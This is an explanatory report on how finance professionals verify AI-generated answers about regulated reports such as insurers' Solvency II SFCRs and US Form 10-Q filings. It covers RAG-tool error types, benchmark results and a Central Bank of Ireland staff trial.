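# Human verification of AI-generated answers in regulated financial reporting: when users check, and how much oversight is needed

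## What does it mean to verify an AI answer in regulated financial reporting?

Verifying an AI answer means comparing it with the source document or an independent calculation before relying on it. In regulated financial reporting, the answers come from generative AI, software that writes text, figures or code on request, and concern documents that companies must publish or file by law. Insurers, banks, audit firms and the authorities that supervise them use these tools to draft parts of the documents and to look things up in them. A person or a board remains accountable for the result. Few researchers have watched finance professionals check AI answers about regulated reports, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, experiments with other kinds of users, and theoretical models.

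### Two regulated reports

The law sets what a regulated financial report must contain, when it is due and who is responsible for it. For example, insurers in the European Union publish a Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) at least once a year under Solvency II, the EU's rules on insurers' capital requirements, governance and disclosure. An SFCR covers the insurer's business and results, governance, risks, valuation of assets and liabilities, and capital. It must also contain a clear and concise summary, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rules. The summary is about four pages long in the *Solvency and financial condition report 2025* (2026) from Croatia osiguranje, an insurer in Zagreb.

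Many readers look first at the solvency ratio, an insurer's available capital divided by the capital the rules require. An insurer with €1,020 million available and a requirement of €500 million has a ratio of 204%.

Actuaries, accountants and risk managers prepare the SFCR, and the insurer's board must approve it before publication. So far, national law has determined whether an outside auditor examines it. An amendment that takes effect on 30 January 2027 will require an audit of the balance sheet, with exemptions for small, simple insurers and for captives (insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks).

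Readers of the SFCR range from policyholders to competitors. SCOR, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), compares the reports across countries, and its *Solvency & Reinsurance in Europe* puts the median solvency ratio at 227% at the end of 2025. The 2027 amendment also splits the SFCR into a slim part for policyholders and a fuller one for market professionals. Lowet, a writer on insurance regulation, expects the first split reports in the second quarter of 2028. Supervisors also read the SFCR and receive a separate regular supervisory report. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors, covers both documents in its *Revised Guidelines on Reporting and Public Disclosure* (2026).

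The American example is Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It contains condensed financial statements and management's account of the quarter. The company's finance staff prepare it. An independent auditor reviews the statements by asking questions and looking for implausible changes in the figures, which is far less thorough than an audit. The chief executive and chief financial officer each personally certify the report, and an authorised officer signs it for the company. Investors, analysts, lenders and SEC staff read it. Foreign private issuers and investment companies do not file one, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*.

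Short filing deadlines are part of the appeal of using AI to draft reports. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S in place of the 10-Q. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) gives the deadline for the new form as 40 or 45 days after the period ends, depending on the company. Mondaq's *SEC Releases Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal* notes that this matches the current 10-Q deadline.

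### How a tool answers a question about a report

Suppose an analyst asks a tool for an insurer's solvency ratio at the end of 2025. Most such tools run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The program calculates a probability for each candidate, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

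P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the successive pieces of text. Each factor measures how well a piece fits the text before it, not whether the ratio is 204%.

A model on its own may never have met the report in question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies it, in four steps:

1. Software cuts the report into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar matters get similar lists.
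2. It turns the analyst's question into a list of the same kind.
3. It picks the passages whose lists lie closest to that of the question.
4. It hands those passages to the model together with the question, and the model writes its answer from them, often with page references.

Every factor in the formula is now conditioned on the retrieved passages as well as the question. If a passage contains "204%", the model becomes far more likely to generate that figure. However, retrieval can still fetch last year's table, and the model can misread a passage or add something that appears in none of them.

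A plausible statement that is false or has no support in the source is usually called a hallucination. Its wording gives little warning, because the model produces a sentence's tone and the number in it by the same process. In *Supervising innovation in insurance*, EIOPA's chair, Hielkema (2026), described a customer who asks a chatbot whether a policy covers a certain kind of damage and immediately gets a clear, reassuring answer that is wrong.

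In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read 3,000 synthetic insurance claims describing workplace injuries and fill in fixed fields for each one. The software guaranteed that every reply had the right format. The researchers then labelled a random 100 claims themselves, and the model's category matched theirs in 91% of cases for the injured body part and 83% for the cause of injury. These error rates are a poor guide to financial reports, because a claim description is far simpler than an SFCR and today's models are much stronger. But whatever the error rate, a reader can't tell from the format whether an entry is correct.

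### Drafting, reviewing and reading

What a wrong answer costs depends on who asked the question. So does the source against which that person can check it.

A preparer uses the tool to draft text for a report. Francony and Cherchali (2025) tested this for the consultancy Milliman in *An application of generative AI in the insurance industry*. Their model drafts an explanation of why an insurer's best estimate liability has moved. This liability is roughly the expected present value of what the insurer will pay out on its policies, less the premiums still to come. Setting up the model took considerable effort, but each run takes less than five minutes, not counting the actuary's checking. The consultants present the result as a first draft for an actuary to work on. If an error in the draft survives to publication, it becomes the insurer's own public statement. The insurer may then have to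 correct and republish the report, and the board that approved it has to explain why. Because the published report does not exist yet, the preparer has to check the draft against ledgers and the output of actuarial models.

An auditor or reviewing actuary uses the tool to check someone else's draft, for instance by asking whether the text agrees with the tables. A wrong "yes" does more harm than a wrong "no", because an error already in the draft, which the review was meant to catch, goes forward with a second professional's name attached. A wrong "no" wastes hours on a discrepancy that does not exist but does little other harm. The reviewer normally has both the draft and the records behind it.

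A supervisor reads finished reports, often many at a time. Hielkema wants supervisors to use AI to identify risks earlier and to hand routine tasks to it, so that staff have time for matters of judgement. A wrong AI answer distorts the supervisor's picture of the insurer but doesn't change the published report. The supervisor may overlook a weak firm or question a sound one needlessly.

Reading errors also carry into later calculations. SCOR estimates that an insurer that passes €1 million of premium to a reinsurer lowers its required capital by €325,000, which is worth about €735,000 of equity at a target ratio of 227%. If a tool swapped two digits and gave the ratio as 272%, the same calculation would give roughly €880,000, which would not look odd.

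### Verification and oversight

Verification is one part of oversight, which includes all the ways people can notice, correct and stop AI errors. Oversight also includes rules on who may use a tool and for what, staff training, records of prompts and answers, sign-off procedures and the power to switch the tool off. EIOPA's 2025 opinion on AI governance takes a similarly broad view. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Integrating AI Systems*, responsible use depends on a combination of measures, and insurers are accountable for the AI systems they use, no matter who developed them.

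The common phrase "human in the loop" describes oversight. It means that a person has a place in the process, but it doesn't specify what that person does. Suppose an analyst at an insurer asks a RAG tool for a sentence on the insurer's year-end solvency position. The tool retrieves a passage about the whole group the insurer belongs to, and writes that the solvency ratio rose to 214%, mainly because interest rates went up. The analyst expected a ratio a little above 200%, so the sentence seems reasonable. The analyst shortens it and marks it as approved. A manager sees the mark and approves the chapter, and the system records both names and the times. Two people were in the loop, and either could have stopped the sentence, but neither opened the capital table. The insurer's own figures in that table are €1,020 million and €500 million, which give a ratio of 204%.

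The same sentence also claims that interest rates caused the rise, which the division does not test. To check that claim, the analyst needs the calculation that breaks down the year's change in capital by cause. Short answers often combine claims like this, and someone who has checked the number can easily feel that the whole sentence is correct.

Several habits look like verification but do not establish that an answer is correct. Reading for plausibility would catch an incorrect ratio of 2,040% but miss an incorrect ratio of 214%. A page reference helps only if the reader checks the page. Asking the tool the same question again also provides weak evidence. Hatzesberger and Nonneman had to store their model's raw replies because the same request can produce different output even with randomness set to zero. If the answers differ, the user learns that something is wrong, but if they agree,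 the model may have made the same mistake twice.

Sometimes the source is unclear. One questioner asked EIOPA how to reconcile two texts on the new SFCR. The amended directive requires certain information on risk sensitivity from insurers that matter to the stability of the financial system, while the more detailed regulation under it appears to apply to insurers in general. An AI answer to "must we disclose this?" could match one of those texts word for word and still be wrong. Someone has to make a legal judgement, because comparing documents does not settle the question.

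### How far European insurers have gone

The broadest figures on insurers' use of generative AI come from EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), in which 347 insurers in 25 countries described their own practice. These insurers write an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026). EIOPA (2025) sent the questionnaire out through national authorities and opened it to any insurer until 15 July 2025. The coverage is good, but firms with an interest in AI had more reason to reply.

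DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that about 65% of respondents were already using generative AI and a further 23% planned to within three years. Insurers described 957 separate uses. EIOPA (2026) classed 64% of the reported uses as back-office work, such as extracting data from invoices, writing emails and contracts, or coding, and 36% as customer-facing. EIOPA sees the emphasis on back-office work as a sign of caution, but this is limited reassurance for reporting, because drafting an SFCR is also back-office work and produces a public document. The figures also do not measure AI use in reporting specifically, and the busiest areas were customer service, claims and sales, according to Lehtmets (2026) in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*.

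Most of this activity was still at the proof-of-concept stage, meaning that insurers were testing tools before building them into their core processes. EIOPA's announcement applies this description to most insurers, while Hielkema's speech applies it to most uses. For customer-facing uses alone, Lehtmets (2026), in *EIOPA's Third IDD Report*, puts the share at 75%.

Hallucination topped the risks that insurers named, ahead of cybersecurity and data protection. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, list consistency checks and the logging of prompts and outputs among the ways insurers try to contain it. A log is useful for oversight because it allows someone to reconstruct an error afterwards, but it doesn't verify the answer at the time. DLA Piper also reports that 38% of respondents used RAG, while 27% used models with neither RAG nor further training on their own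 data. Staff in the latter group have no retrieved passage to check an answer against, so they have to find the source themselves. 49% of insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023, and Mitton and Smith put the share at almost 70% among those already using generative AI.

Most of the systems insurers had adopted were "assisted", meaning that they work under human oversight. Only 84 of the 957 uses involved agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little or no human intervention, and 35 of those were in the back office. EIOPA's *Insurance, innovation and investment* (2026) is slightly more guarded, describing adoption as "cautious and often human-in-the-loop". These labels describe how a firm has designed a system. An insurer would have to observe its staff to know how often they open the source. The replies date from the summer of 2025, when respondents already expected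 more autonomous systems to spread in the medium term, which DLA Piper gives as three to five years.

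## How do AI answers about financial reports go wrong?

An AI answer can pick up an error at any step between the user's question and the finished text. According to *FinFIRST* (2026), a set of test questions for AI systems that search financial sources, such a system must find authoritative sources that are still valid, pick the correct company and period, align units and definitions, reconcile evidence, calculate correctly, and support its conclusion. Knowing these steps helps a reviewer, because a check that exposes one kind of error can miss another.

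Take an invented insurer with these figures in its SFCR for 2025:

| | Own funds | Capital requirement | Solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | €840m | €600m | 140% |
| End of 2024 | €780m | €520m | 150% |

An analyst asks a RAG tool what an insurer's solvency ratio is and why it changed. A correct answer is that the ratio fell from 150% to 140% because the capital requirement grew by 15%, while own funds (the Solvency II term for available capital) grew by only 8%.

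### Unclear questions

The analyst's question doesn't specify a date. If the insurer belongs to a group, the group also has its own ratio. Solvency II sets a lower minimum capital requirement as well, which gives another ratio. An AI tool may choose one of these figures without asking which one the analyst wants.

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) tested how often a model stops when given short finance problems written to have no single valid answer, for example because an input is missing or the text doesn't say whether payments fall at the start or the end of a period. Even when told to look for such flaws before calculating, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave a number in 27.5% of cases. It identified the right flaw in 65.4% of cases but responded correctly in only 55.8%. Newer models may do better, and questions about a filing differ from textbook formulas, but users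 face the same difficulty because they see a number with no sign that the tool had to guess.

Relative dates cause similar trouble, since the meaning of "last year" depends on when the query was written. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test in which AI systems write reports in response to financial queries, therefore gives its automatic grader the date of each query.

A reader who gets "140%" can't see which entity or requirement the tool picked. If the analyst also asks for the entity, the date and the type of requirement, anyone can compare them with the table's heading.

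### Wrong or missing passages

Insurers reuse much of their wording from one SFCR to the next, so a similarity search can easily return last year's report. The tool then answers 150%, a stale answer that was correct a year ago. A reader would probably not notice, because 150% is an ordinary ratio and the page reference leads to a real page with that figure on it. Searching the document for "150%" would also seem to confirm the answer. The reader can catch the error by checking the date of the report and the date above the column. The column date matters because the 2025 report also contains the old ratio for comparison.

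Other answers fail because the evidence is spread over many pages. In their tool for reading annual reports, Hatzesberger and Nonneman split each report into passages of up to 2,000 characters and gave the model at most ten. That is enough to find a ratio that appears on one line, but explaining why the ratio changed may require the own funds table, the breakdown of the requirement by type of risk, and the commentary on the year.

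In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) measured how much a limited search can miss. They wrote 540 questions about 2,163 documents, almost all of them SEC filings. In a trial with standardised search queries, six searches returning five passages each found everything needed to answer 57% of the questions, but only 10% of those about an investment manager's three largest holdings.

A model with incomplete evidence may guess the missing information or wrongly report that it doesn't exist. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found errors of the second kind. The study had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos from the official documents of 30 large US companies, then used software to check 77,272 claims against those documents. The documents contradicted 402 claims by one of the systems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running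 on GPT-5.5. Of these, 132 wrongly stated that a company had not disclosed a figure. For example, a memo on the retailer Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release reported an increase of 0.8%.

When an AI wrongly answers "not disclosed", the error is hard to check because there is no figure to look up. The reader has to search the report for the item under each name it might have.

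### The right number with the wrong meaning

Even with the right passage, a model can take a figure from the wrong row or column, or attach the wrong label to it. Zhu and colleagues call this "right number, wrong account". The digits match the filing, but they belong to another entity, concept, period or unit. Their test produced examples of each:

- **Entity:** GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group held 256 shares in Take-Two Interactive. One firm in the group held 256, while the group held 2,854,645.
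- **Concept:** Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within one year as its total current debt. The result was about 1% too low.
- **Period:** DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a first-quarter figure for Microsoft's debt at the end of the financial year.
- **Unit:** Claude Opus 5.5 read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars, and turned $542 into $0.54 million.

A reader with some knowledge of the companies might question 256 shares. Nobody would question a debt figure that is 1% out.

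In the example, suppose that €690m of the €840m is Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality class, and the rest is in lower classes that also count towards the requirement. The tool finds €690m in the own funds table, divides it by €600m and reports a ratio of 115%. Both inputs are in the report and the division is correct, so repeating the calculation reproduces the error. The drop would startle someone who remembers last year's 150%, but a newcomer might accept 115% because it is still above the legal minimum of 100%. To find the error, the reader has to compare the numerator's label with the definition of the ratio, which includes all own funds eligible to cover the requirement.

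*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in the denominator. An AI agent had to judge how significant one division of the machinery maker Caterpillar was. It calculated the division's revenue as a share of total company revenue and got 19.1%. The agent had also retrieved the appropriate denominator, the revenue of all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%.

Models also make errors with tables. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos for Luo and colleagues found that models had swapped two adjacent rows in a table of company forecasts. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn about tables that combine several currencies and valuation dates, though none of their models made an error with one.

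Readers can spot some of these errors without checking the source. The Home Depot memo gives the quarter's net sales as $39.7 billion and, in the same paragraph, sales of building materials alone as $52.8 billion. The second figure must cover a longer period, presumably the full year. The paragraph also says that decor sales fell by 0.3% and then that no listed item declined. A reader would have caught both problems by comparing the memo's statements with each other, which takes seconds.

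### Wrong calculations and explanations

Suppose the tool finds the correct ratio but swaps two digits and writes 104%. Most professional readers would notice, because an insurer at 104% is close to breaching its requirement and a fall of 46 percentage points in one year would be big news. They could confirm the error by dividing €840m by €600m, which gives 140%. But swapping two digits in SCOR's median of 227% gives 272%, which would not look unusual.

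Copying errors seem uncommon in the strongest models. Zhu and colleagues checked separately whether the digits and arithmetic in each claim matched the source. For every type of filing, at least 97.7% of claims from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed, as did at least 91.6% of claims from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The check ignores signs and factors of a thousand, so claims that passed could still contain numerical errors.

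Counts of arithmetic errors depend on how the errors are classified. Guan and colleagues attributed only two of 190 wrong answers by finance agents to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. In one, an agent calculated the effect of lower interest rates on Citibank's pension expense as −27 + 21 = −6, then reported an increase of $6 million. Guan and colleagues classified each answer by its earliest cause, so a growth rate calculated from the wrong input counts as a problem with the source. In the memos, which were counted under different rules, wrong growth rates made up between 6% and 25% of the contradicted claims, depending on the system.

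By that rule, 76% of the 190 errors came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and another 17% from a wrong definition, method or interpretation. Mismatched entities, units or measures accounted for 4%, and wrong periods for under 2%. A language model classified the errors in a single request and no person checked the results, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The broad pattern, in which re-running the calculations would catch few of the errors, does fit the other tests.

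Explanations are harder to check than figures. For example, a solvency ratio might fall from 150% to 140% because the capital requirement rose by €80m while own funds rose by €60m from a larger base. If the requirement had stayed at €520m, the ratio would have risen to about 162%. An AI tool might wrongly write, "The solvency ratio fell from 150% to 140% because own funds fell." A reader who checked only the percentages would miss the error, since both are correct and a loss of capital is a common cause of a falling ratio.

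The reader has to check the numerator and the denominator separately for both years to see that the reason is false. These figures alone don't show whether the requirement rose because of riskier investments, more business or something else.

Often nothing in the source directly contradicts an invented explanation. The practitioner who read the memos found claims about events after the reporting period stated as established facts. Luo and colleagues note that their software tends to label such claims "unverified", even when a memo's whole outlook depends on them, because no sentence in the filings conflicts with them.

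AI answers can also overstate what a correct figure shows. One agent in the study by Guan and colleagues found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations are due in more than five years. It called this the majority and concluded that the schedule limits short-term pressure on the company's cash.

The false explanation might even cite the page on own funds, which shows that they went up. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the cited source supported each number and its meaning. On questions about financial statements, 2.5% of claims by GPT-6 Astra failed this test, as did 3.8% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 18.5% by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

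*Prudential Reliability of Large Language Models in Reinsurance* (Dong, 2025) reports that even when models used retrieval, approved sources supported only 90% of outputs, leaving one in ten without support. Dong works for a reinsurance analytics firm, which has an interest in showing that well-governed AI is reliable.

### Mistakes already in the report

An answer can also match its source exactly and still be wrong, because the source itself contains an error. Suppose the summary of the SFCR gives the ratio as 142%, a figure left over from an earlier draft, while the capital table has the final amounts of €840m and €600m, which make it 140%. If the tool quotes the summary, a reader who opens the cited page will find 142% there and approve the answer. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to compare the answer with the table or recalculate the ratio.

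*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether AI models can find such inconsistencies by themselves. It used simplified financial statements of 43 large US companies, altering one figure at a time. Fourteen models judged whether each set of statements was consistent. The main test contained 62 altered sets and 43 unaltered ones.

Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements as wrong, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. They also flagged all the planted errors, but flagging everything doesn't help a reviewer tell correct statements from wrong ones. Arithmetic mistakes were not usually the cause. Panda reviewed the 41 false alarms from an older model, GPT-4.1, and found that the arithmetic was correct in 39. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion.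 The simplified statement had left out the other assets that made up the difference.

The instructions were partly responsible, because they listed simple sums of this kind for the models to check. The result therefore applies to one prompt, and these models may do better with a different one. Under the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms and caught all 62 errors, but some of the altered figures had stray decimals that made them easy to spot. After Panda rounded the figures as a real report would, the model caught 79% of the errors.

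### How often current systems err

Hatzesberger and Nonneman ran the test closest to the solvency example, asking five models for the solvency ratios of AXA, Generali and Zurich. The table shows their results alongside those for US filings. All the figures come from tests of AI systems, mostly scored automatically, and don't show which errors finance professionals would have caught.

| Test | Task | Models and date | Errors |
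|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzesberger and Nonneman | Solvency ratios from three 2025 annual reports | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller GPT models, 2026 | None in 300 answers |
| Hatzesberger and Nonneman | Financial strength ratings from the same reports | The same models, 2026 | 28% for GPT-5.4 mini, 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, none for the others |
| Zhu and colleagues | Figures from company financial statements | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October 2026 | Right number with the wrong meaning in 0.7%, 1.8% and 5.4% of claims |
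| Zhu and colleagues | Shareholdings of investment managers | The same models, October 2026 | Right number with the wrong meaning in 17.3%, 18.2% and 34.3% of claims |
| Luo and colleagues | Investment memos of 900 to 1,200 words | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, qwen3.8-flash, June to August 2026 | 1.2% to 1.8% of claims contradicted, 37% to 41% of memos affected |

The perfect score on solvency ratios is encouraging, but it covers only three insurers. Each model read each report twenty times, which shows that its answers are stable but not how accurate it would be on a fourth insurer's report. A tool that failed on one insurer in five would still get all three right about half the time. The request was also unusually clear, since it specified the group, the year and a percentage.

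The shareholding questions are hard because many ask for the combined holding of a manager and its affiliates, and the rules on whom to include aren't printed next to the numbers. These group questions made up 11% of the test but accounted for 44% of the errors of meaning. The limited search also missed some of the evidence. A financial analyst reviewed 360 of the claims and judged the automatic scoring slightly too generous overall.

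The memo results show how a low error rate per claim turns into a high one per document. If each of *n* claims is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 50 claims per memo, and 1.28% of its claims were contradicted. The formula puts the share of memos with at least one contradicted claim at 47%, and the observed share was 41%. Codex made 63 claims per memo, and 1.77% were contradicted. The formula gives 68% for Codex, but the observed share was only 37%. Its errors were clustered, averaging three per affected memo, so a reviewer who finds one error in such a memo has good reason to look for more.

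The rate of 1% to 2% is probably too low. It counts only direct contradictions, and the software could fully confirm only 37% to 47% of the claims. Many of the others were partly confirmed or involved judgement, and 5% to 11% remained unresolved. People checked 200 of the contradictions and agreed with the software on 188. Luo and colleagues also audited the claims that the software had passed as correct, but their paper leaves the results blank.

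### Two scores that need care

An earlier study, KPMG Germany's *Evaluation of Generative AI Using the Example of Insurance Companies* (2025), compared AI-generated insurance texts with passages that experts had written for public reports. It covered more than 200 texts on actuarial work, accounting and risk management. Accuracy was 57% with simple prompts and 76% with more specific ones. Adding "meta-prompts", which give the model more layered instructions about structure and context, raised it to 98%. KPMG's own actuaries, risk managers and auditors reviewed the texts and put accuracy at 60%, 78% and 99% for the three types of prompt.

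This is one of the few results based partly on the judgement of finance professionals, but KPMG has a commercial interest in it. The reviewers were KPMG employees, and the better prompts came from its own libraries, which the study presents as an example for companies to follow. The study doesn't name the model or explain whether the percentages count statements or whole texts. The first improvement, from 57% to 76%, is not statistically significant (p = 0.1), though the second clearly is. The study is good evidence that instructions matter a great deal, but it gives little reason to expect 98% elsewhere.

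*FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores at the other extreme. Nine models wrote complete financial research reports for 244 tasks, and the best, MiniMax M2.7, scored 22.6 out of 100. None of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In a pilot, three senior finance professionals read 75 AI-generated reports and gave every one the lowest mark for readiness.

An AI judge looked for features such as a proper front page, the publisher's identity, compliance statements and sources for charts, so these scores don't mean that three quarters of the content was false. The formula also cuts the credit for such details when a report doesn't look like institutional research. MiniMax M2.7 scored 40.0 for looking like such a report and 46.6 for completeness, which combine to the much lower 22.6. Written instructions based on common failures raised the score for looking like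 institutional research by 34 points and the completeness score by 14, on average across five models. An SFCR has a prescribed structure, so a preparer could use a template to supply much of what was missing, but finding wrong figures would need a separate check.

### Why a score on one task says little about another

Old test scores are a poor guide to how accurate today's tools are. Panda notes that in 2023, GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval gave a wrong answer or no answer to 81% of the questions in a test about public companies. Current models are much better at finding simple figures, with error rates that can be close to zero.

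Models still do much better on some tasks than on others. Panda also cites a 2025 test in which leading models got 95.6% of simple look-ups right but almost none of the calculations with several variables. Hatzesberger and Nonneman found that the same small models, reading the same three reports, scored 100% on solvency ratios but roughly 70% on ratings. The models had the correct passages, but AXA's report gives one set of ratings for the holding company and another for its main insurance subsidiaries, and the models chose between them inconsistently.

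Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. After Zhu and colleagues corrected faults in their scoring software, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that passed the check on meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the model's answers had not changed. Refusals also make models harder to compare, because a system that skips difficult questions can have a low error rate and still leave the user with more work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declined to answer about 17% of the items, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined 3%.

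Finally, a tool's average error rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a tool gets 0.5% of simple figures and 20% of explanations wrong (both rates are invented). A team that asks for 90 figures and 10 explanations should expect two or three errors in 100 answers, while a team that asks for 50 of each should expect about ten. In the insurer example, the analyst could use a test on solvency ratios to judge how far to trust "140%", but would learn very little from it about the explanation after "because".

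## What happened when a regulator's staff used AI to read insurers' reports?

Most of the error rates above come from AI systems working alone. In 2024 the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises Irish insurers, tested how well its staff worked with and without an AI tool. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 143 employees, about 7% of the bank's staff. About half answered questions about an insurer's SFCR, and the rest looked up figures in an insurance dataset. The tool improved the answers about the report, but people who used it to look up figures made more mistakes.

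### How the trial worked

The researchers invited all staff to take part and let them choose between the two tasks, called Documents and Data. Everyone first took a baseline test without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the main task with or without an AI tool.

In the Documents task, participants had an hour to answer twelve questions about one Irish insurer's SFCR. Some questions were factual, such as who owned the firm. Others required a description of its outsourcing or a judgement on whether it reported adequately on its internal controls. One group worked from a PDF, while the other had a RAG chatbot that searched the report by keyword and by similarity and ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That model is now several generations old, so the size of the effects may be different with current tools.

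The Data task had six questions, which together required 40 values from the standard tables that insurers file under Solvency II. People without AI had a spreadsheet with pivot tables. The others asked questions in ordinary English, which GPT-4o translated into database queries. The software then ran each query and showed the result.

Two of the bank's subject experts scored each Documents answer from 0 (incorrect) to 4 (very good), and the researchers averaged the two scores. In the Data task, graders marked each value right or wrong. The graders did not know who had used AI.

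Carey (2024), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, publicly registered the design before the trial, with quality as the main outcome and self-reported time as the second. This made it harder for the team to pick a flattering measure of success afterwards. Under the registered design, people with the AI tool would also receive the documents or data, so they could check its answers against them.

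About a quarter of participants dropped out, partly because of holidays and other work. Of the 175 people who completed the baseline test, 32 are missing from the final results. Fitzpatrick and colleagues don't say how many of those 32 had been given the AI tool. If people who struggled with the tool were more likely to drop out, the results make it look better than it was.

| | Without AI | With AI |
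|---|---|---|
| Documents: average quality, 0 to 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents: average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data: correct values out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data: average time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

### Better and faster answers about the SFCR

The 76 people in the Documents task scored 17% higher with AI and took 34% less time. The gain in quality is less certain than the gain in speed. Adjusting for people's jobs, education, experience with AI and baseline scores reduced the quality gain from 0.32 to 0.227 points. With a standard error of 0.112, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.45. Two other methods gave 0.30 and 0.34. The time saving was still about 14 minutes after adjustment.

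The adjusted quality gain may be too low because the researchers appear to have adjusted for whether people left questions in the main task unanswered. If the tool helped people finish within the hour, that adjustment removes part of its benefit.

The scores measure completeness as well as accuracy. In the graders' examples for the question about the insurer's business model, an answer that correctly describes what the firm sells and to whom scores 2. An answer that adds its premium income, market position, main risks and strategy scores 4. One that wrongly says the report doesn't describe the business model scores 0. An average of 2.21 therefore suggests that many answers were incomplete even with AI, but it can't be converted into an error rate.

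People who had done badly on the baseline test gained the most from AI. Those in the bottom half averaged 1.38 on that test and 2.12 with AI on the main task, close to the 2.28 that the top half scored with AI. But that increase overstates the tool's effect, because some people who do badly on a short test will do better on the next one anyway. A fairer comparison is with people in the same half who worked without AI. In the top half, they scored 2.05, so the gain from AI was about 0.2 points. In the bottom half, they scored roughly 1.7, judging from the overall averages, so the gain was about 0.4.

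The results also varied widely between questions. The tool helped most when the answer was in one part of the report. On the question of whether the roles of the board and its committees were clear, people with AI averaged 2.56 and people without it averaged 1.14. People with AI did worse on the business model question, which required details from all over the report, averaging 1.10 against 1.93 for people without it.

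The chatbot's limited search may have missed some of those details, which someone leafing through the PDF would come across. Answers from people using AI also varied more on the business model than on the board's roles, possibly because participants rephrased the question, tried several prompts or edited the chatbot's answers. If so, their extra work did not make up for what the tool had missed.

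Better labelling of reports might help with such questions. The Central Bank of Ireland has started a project to tag sections of supervisory reports, including SFCRs, so relevant information is easier to find, according to the European Commission's *Designing the automated data labelling platform for AI cases*.

The wording of some questions favoured the AI group. Several could be read as asking for a plain yes or no, but the graders gave such answers only 0 or 1. On the question about the board's roles, about 25% of people without AI gave a plain yes or no, compared with fewer than 5% of those with it, because the chatbot usually wrote something longer. That question accounts for more than a third of the overall difference in quality. Without it, the gap would be about 0.22 points instead of 0.32.

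Short answers don't explain the whole difference on that question. Even if every yes-or-no answer had scored 0, the other people without AI would have averaged about 1.5, still far below 2.56.

### More mistakes with figures

The tool had the opposite effect in the Data task. The 67 participants got an average of 3.5 values wrong without AI and 7.7 with it. Adjusting for their backgrounds reduced the difference only slightly, from 4.2 values to 3.9.

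These were escaped errors, because participants had submitted their answers as finished work. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since participants with AI used an average of 34 of their 60 minutes and could have spent some of the remaining time comparing the tool's figures with the data.

Some mistakes came from how participants phrased their questions. Participants who left out the word "ratio" when asking about the solvency ratio got the wrong output. Others left out "SCR", short for solvency capital requirement, and received figures for the minimum capital requirement too. Prompts closer to the original question tended to produce better scores. Some people also spent extra time asking about premiums for each of twelve lines of business separately, although the tool could list them all in one reply.

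Fitzpatrick and colleagues suspect that letting staff choose their task affected the result. The Data task attracted more technical people, and 49 of the 67 got full marks on its baseline test. People who can already use a pivot table have little to gain from a chatbot. The comparison within the task is still fair because the researchers assigned the tool at random, but the trial gives little idea of how less technical staff would have done. It also can't show why AI helped in one task and hurt in the other, because the two tasks also had different participants and tools.

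### What users said about checking

The researchers sent a survey to the 175 people who had completed the baseline test, and 51 (29%) replied. Of the respondents who had used AI, 33% said they took the tool's answer directly as their final answer, and another 50% said they combined it with their own knowledge. Two thirds found the tool effective or very effective.

These percentages come from fewer than 51 people, because the survey also went to staff who had worked without AI. If half of the respondents had used the tool, the 33% would represent about eight people. Staff who replied may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

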